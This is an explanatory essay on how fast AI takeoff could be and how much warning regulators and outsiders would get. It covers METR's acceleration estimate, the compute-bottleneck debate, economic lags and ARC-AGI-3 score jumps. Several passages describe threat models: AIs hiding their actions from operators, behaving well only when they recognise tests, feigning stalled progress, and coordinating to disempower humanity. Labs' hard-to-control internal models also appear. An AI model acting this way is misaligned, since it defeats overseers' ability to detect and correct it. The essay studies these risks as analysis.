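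According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details about bottlenecks. These data would help most in estimating *r* and σ. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but readers have to trust METR on this. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

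### Does a doubling refute the compute objection?

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the findings rule out the strongest views about bottlenecks. He argues that more labour has already made progress about twice as fast, and that a shortage of compute didn't prevent it. On the equal-weights model above, if σ = 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double the pace of progress.

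Davidson still thinks compute could become a constraint. He has always found it most plausible that bottlenecks would appear somewhat later, and a doubling is too early to test that. Algorithms that work only at large scale could also slow progress if training compute stopped growing. So although he now expects full automation of AI R&D considerably sooner, he is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, and still calls it "far from inevitable".

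In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) challenges the premise that labour produced the doubling. Tadepalli reasons that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since experiments are a separate use of chips. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

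Greenblatt's formula shows why the share could fall so far. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the resulting growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by that 55 percent gives AI a 44 percent share.

Tadepalli's argument weakens Davidson's reply considerably. If Anthropic expanded labour and compute together, we can't use its record to judge how well labour works without more compute, which is the situation the objection describes. Figures for the company's research compute over the past year would help establish whether it did.

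### How far is this from 100,000-fold?

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires researchers to work more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the pace. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.

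After months of faster progress, the remaining ideas are also harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate rises to about a 10-fold increase in labour for research to go twice as fast. Anthropic staff informally report about 12-fold. Greenblatt's formula gives only 3.5-fold because it leaves out both the fixed growth in training compute and the depletion of ideas.

Kwa's July estimate, based on how much code Anthropic produces, is lower still. Eight times as much code would make researchers about 2.8 times as productive if coding used to take half their time and AI helps with nothing else. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI tends to write longer code and people now write programs that they wouldn't previously have bothered with. The estimates cover different months and different kinds of work, but none is close to 100,000.

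The two figures also measure different things. Cotra's 10-fold means researchers get ten days' work done in each day, which is worth more than having ten times as many people. With Davidson's allowance for duplicated effort, matching it would take a workforce about 27 times as large. The 100,000-fold workforce in the post's scenario would be about 3,700 times the size of that one.

The post's scenario starts with AI that can do everything the lab's staff do. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". People still choose and direct that work, so Anthropic can't get full replacements for its researchers just by running AI on spare chips.

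The gap could still close quickly. Cotra argues that if each improvement in AI speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require the feedback to keep getting stronger even as ideas become harder to find and experiments compete for chips. One year of doubled progress is too little evidence to tell whether it will.

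## How much warning would a fast but gradual takeoff give?

A three-year takeoff can give some people less than three years of warning, because warning time starts only when the signs are clear enough to act on, which may be well after takeoff has begun. The warning is also of little use if people need more time to respond than they have left.

Suppose a regulator needs 18 months to draft rules and bring them into force. Whether the rules take effect before 100%-AI is developed depends on when the regulator starts and how long takeoff lasts.

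| When the regulator starts | Three-year takeoff | Nine-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months before takeoff | 27 months early | just in time |
| At the start of takeoff | 18 months early | 9 months late |
| Halfway through | just in time | 13.5 months late |
| Two-thirds of the way through | 6 months late | 15 months late |

Both takeoffs could be perfectly smooth. In the shorter one, though, the regulator has to act on a forecast, before takeoff has even begun.

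Acceleration makes this harder. Suppose effective compute has to grow 10,000-fold, and grows 5-fold in the first year, 20-fold in the second and 100-fold in the third. After two years it has grown 100-fold, which is half the distance on a logarithmic scale, but only a third of the time is left. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first year's growth at the end of that year would expect the rest to take nearly five more years, but it takes two.

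Rules can also be out of date by the time they take effect. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives Davidson's most likely case as AI compressing three years of progress into one. At that rate, AI would make four and a half years of ordinary progress during the regulator's 18 months.

### Why the economy may react late

People outside AI companies will mostly notice AI through its effects on jobs and output, and those effects may come late. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that the use of aligned AI would take about ten years to spread from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, compared with his guess of three years for AI capabilities.

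Computers and the internet took decades to noticeably affect economic growth. Davidson also expected workers and organisations to resist AI that would replace them. Many people would be wary of handing over decisions to AI even with strong evidence that it was safe, and the economy can't change faster than humans approve the changes.

Davidson wasn't confident that impact would keep lagging behind capabilities. A company might at first keep its best AI for its own research instead of selling it. Once that research stopped yielding much, the company would want to deploy its AI, by then superhuman, and the economic effects could arrive very suddenly. If AI were misaligned, its impact could even grow faster than its capabilities. Human decisions would limit what the AIs did until the AIs realised that together they could disempower humanity, and tried to do so.

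Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it was adding $3 trillion a year to the world economy, not counting its work on AI R&D. He called this estimate especially uncertain. AI could add $3 trillion a year by automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks. He expected it to be able to do more than 60% of them, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity.

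Later figures make this outcome look more likely. If frontier AI companies' revenue keeps growing roughly fourfold a year from its December 2025 level, it won't reach $3 trillion until mid-2029. The AI Futures Project thinks AI will probably be able to replace a company's research staff before that, in 2027. The comparison is loose, because revenue can understate AI's economic value and an AI that can do research may not be able to disempower humanity.

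Scott Alexander makes a similar comparison in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines AGI more loosely than Davidson, as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and estimates how long several later developments would take.

| Time from AGI until... | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under |
|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years |
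| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years |
| humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years |

Alexander expects superhuman AI to arrive, in most cases, before AGI has finished spreading through the economy. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread, and he estimates about ten for AGI because AI has so far spread faster. AGI could also do much of the work of installing itself and training a firm's staff. He thinks regulation is the main reason the spread might take longer.

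The last two rows have the same figures, so someone who waited for AI to automate half of knowledge work before acting could easily be too late.

### Can overseers see the curve steepen?

Developers can test their models directly instead of waiting for economic statistics. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) that continuous progress helps them do this, because an AI that is bad at deceiving people will come before one that is good at it. Kulveit imagines developers testing a model for deception throughout its training. If the model's deception scores began to climb steeply, they could slow down or stop. They could also test remedies on the clumsy deceivers, whose behaviour would persuade more people that the danger was real.

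One commenter objected with an extreme case where a new algorithm takes a model from nothing to a preschooler's level in 24 hours and to superintelligence in the next 24. Kulveit replied that developers would still have to choose to continue past human level, and that sensible ones would have monitoring fast enough to catch it. The commenter expected the climb to take a year or two, but thought even this was too short because hard safety problems would take longer to solve and competition would rule out a pause. Another commenter warned that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving at about human level.

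Kulveit's argument applies best to the people who run the training. They can stop a run within hours, so they may have time to react even to a very rapid rise in capabilities, if they are willing to stop and the tests are reliable. Legislators take much longer to act, and they usually depend on developers for the test results.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already questioned whether precursors give any warning, in a 2021 response to Christiano. He agreed that there is always some precursor, but noted that the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction came only an hour after one that almost did.

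He also argued that a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, while a slightly more capable AI that could hide everything would be free to act. The operators might therefore see nothing alarming until it was too late. Yudkowsky doubted that governments would respond well even to clear signs. He pointed out that regulators had kept to their usual slow pace during the Covid pandemic, although its waves were fairly predictable.

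Kulveit's tests partly address the point about hiding, since developers can look for deception before an AI attempts something harmful. An AI that is still imperfect at hiding should sometimes be caught, unless it can recognise the tests and behave well during them.

An accident might also alert people. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before humans lose the ability to stop AI, there will be a "warning shot", a disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. Current AI fails in strange and uncoordinated ways, and an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might try something unlikely to succeed instead of waiting. But people may keep erratic AIs away from dangerous systems, and companies could pass off small accidents as ordinary bugs.

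### Would extra time help with alignment?

People also disagree about how much safety researchers could do with more time. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff gives society time to respond and coordinate, while a continuous one makes it easier for developers to use each generation of AI to align the next. Developers may be able to do this even if takeoff is fairly fast.

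John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that more time with weaker AI would add little, because the most dangerous problems are ones that experiments don't reveal. In an exchange with Davidson on LessWrong, he imagined a group that can find only 80 percent of a system's problems by trying things and seeing what goes wrong, however long it tries. The group finds half of that 80 percent in the first week, another quarter in the next two weeks, an eighth in the four weeks after that, and so on. It has found nearly 78 percent of all the problems after nine months and just over 79 percent after three years.

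Davidson answered that the example assumes failure from the start. Nobody knows whether any of the problems that experiments can't reveal is fatal. If none is, extra time could help researchers find the last dangerous problem. They could also use more capable models to demonstrate risks to colleagues, test proposed solutions and do some of the alignment work.

Wentworth replied that demonstrations and tests help only with visible problems. He also expected that by the time AI could greatly speed up the hard parts of alignment, it would already have set off a runaway takeoff. Davidson thought a leading company might put its AIs to work on alignment first, and that some of this work might need less compute than making AI more capable. If so, a shortage of chips would slow takeoff more than it slowed alignment research.

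Wentworth thinks time is valuable for developing mathematical tools to look inside models. But he thinks researchers can make most of that progress without powerful AI, so he considers a year before takeoff about as valuable as a year during it.

### The view that there will be no takeoff

Many people who aren't worried about extinction expect AGI soon but don't think it will change the world much. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2026 that this belief in a very slow takeoff, or none, explains much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. To illustrate this disagreement, she imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft.

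On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes. It then produces centuries' worth of new technology within months or even days. On the slower view, the feedback loop also requires physical automation, including of chip production. Outsiders would see some of this before AI could do all of science, and the world would become unrecognisable over several years. Sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or merely to keep it from slowing down.

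Alexander expects a takeoff but acknowledges that sceptics have one strong argument. New technology usually comes from tinkering, and many people have to work with one generation of tools before anyone can invent the next. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, even a superintelligence can't fit a century of technology into one year. He answers that technological progress has already sped up by many orders of magnitude over human history, so such a speed must be possible in principle.

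Economic figures from 2026 fit the sceptics' view. McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. In November, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years.

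But these figures can't show that the sceptics are right, because people who expect a very fast takeoff also expect little economic change at first. The deployment lags Davidson describes would produce similar figures.

### How fast did ARC-AGI-3 scores rise?

Scores on tests of ability can change much sooner than economic statistics. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of the same name, made up of puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1%.

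Scores on ARC-AGI-3 hardly moved at first. On 1 June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced a record of 1.5%. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's November figure of 70.3% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Another of his November posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

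The best score passed through intermediate values but rose in large steps. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change". Someone who decided on 1 June to raise the alarm once a model scored 10% would have waited less than eight weeks, and by the end of September the best score was above 60%.

Part of this steepness comes from how such tests work, since a model that understands most of a game can still fail it by pursuing the wrong goal. On 1 June ARC Prize noted that Opus 4.8 treated the games as objects and systems, while its predecessor had treated them as pictures. Opus 4.8 passed some early levels before committing to a wrong sub-goal. These details showed more progress than its score of 1.5%.

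Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a human, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need more moves than people even when it solved a game. On a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Steady gains in understanding can therefore produce a sudden rise in scores, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests. But researchers who studied how the models played could see improvement earlier, which supports Kulveit's view.

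The test setup also affects when people notice an ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol without any change to the model. One setting let it keep its reasoning between moves, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. With similar settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September. The Decoder explains that ARC Prize uses a standard setup to compare models fairly. That setup may still understate what a model can do with its developer's own software.

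Scores can overstate progress too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that independent tests suggested smaller gains for Opus 5, and that training aimed at this kind of task may have contributed to its score. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work, and ARC Prize does not consider Astra AGI. Even so, anyone watching only productivity and company profits would have missed a large change in what AI could do.

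### What outsiders learn, and when

Davidson expected AI's impact on AI R&D to keep up closely with its capabilities, because companies face few barriers to using AI in their own research. The earliest signs of takeoff would then appear inside AI companies, and outsiders would depend on what those companies disclosed.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it either observes such a speed-up or expects one. In an amended S-1 securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Announcing an expected speed-up gives outsiders more warning than waiting to observe it, but they can't easily check a forecast that rests on unpublished information.

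METR had published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration five days earlier, about 13 months after the faster progress began. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because a new trend takes time to show up in the data. But 13 months is longer than an entire nine-month takeoff. In a separate November review, METR said Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

Outsiders may also be unable to test the most capable models. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees reportedly no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal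 doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

Keeping a dangerous model unreleased can protect the public from misuse, but it also shortens the warning that public tests give. If internal models were six months ahead of public ones, people relying on public scores would see the start of a nine-month takeoff with only three months left. Outside evaluators with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic could recover much of that time if the company let them publish their findings.
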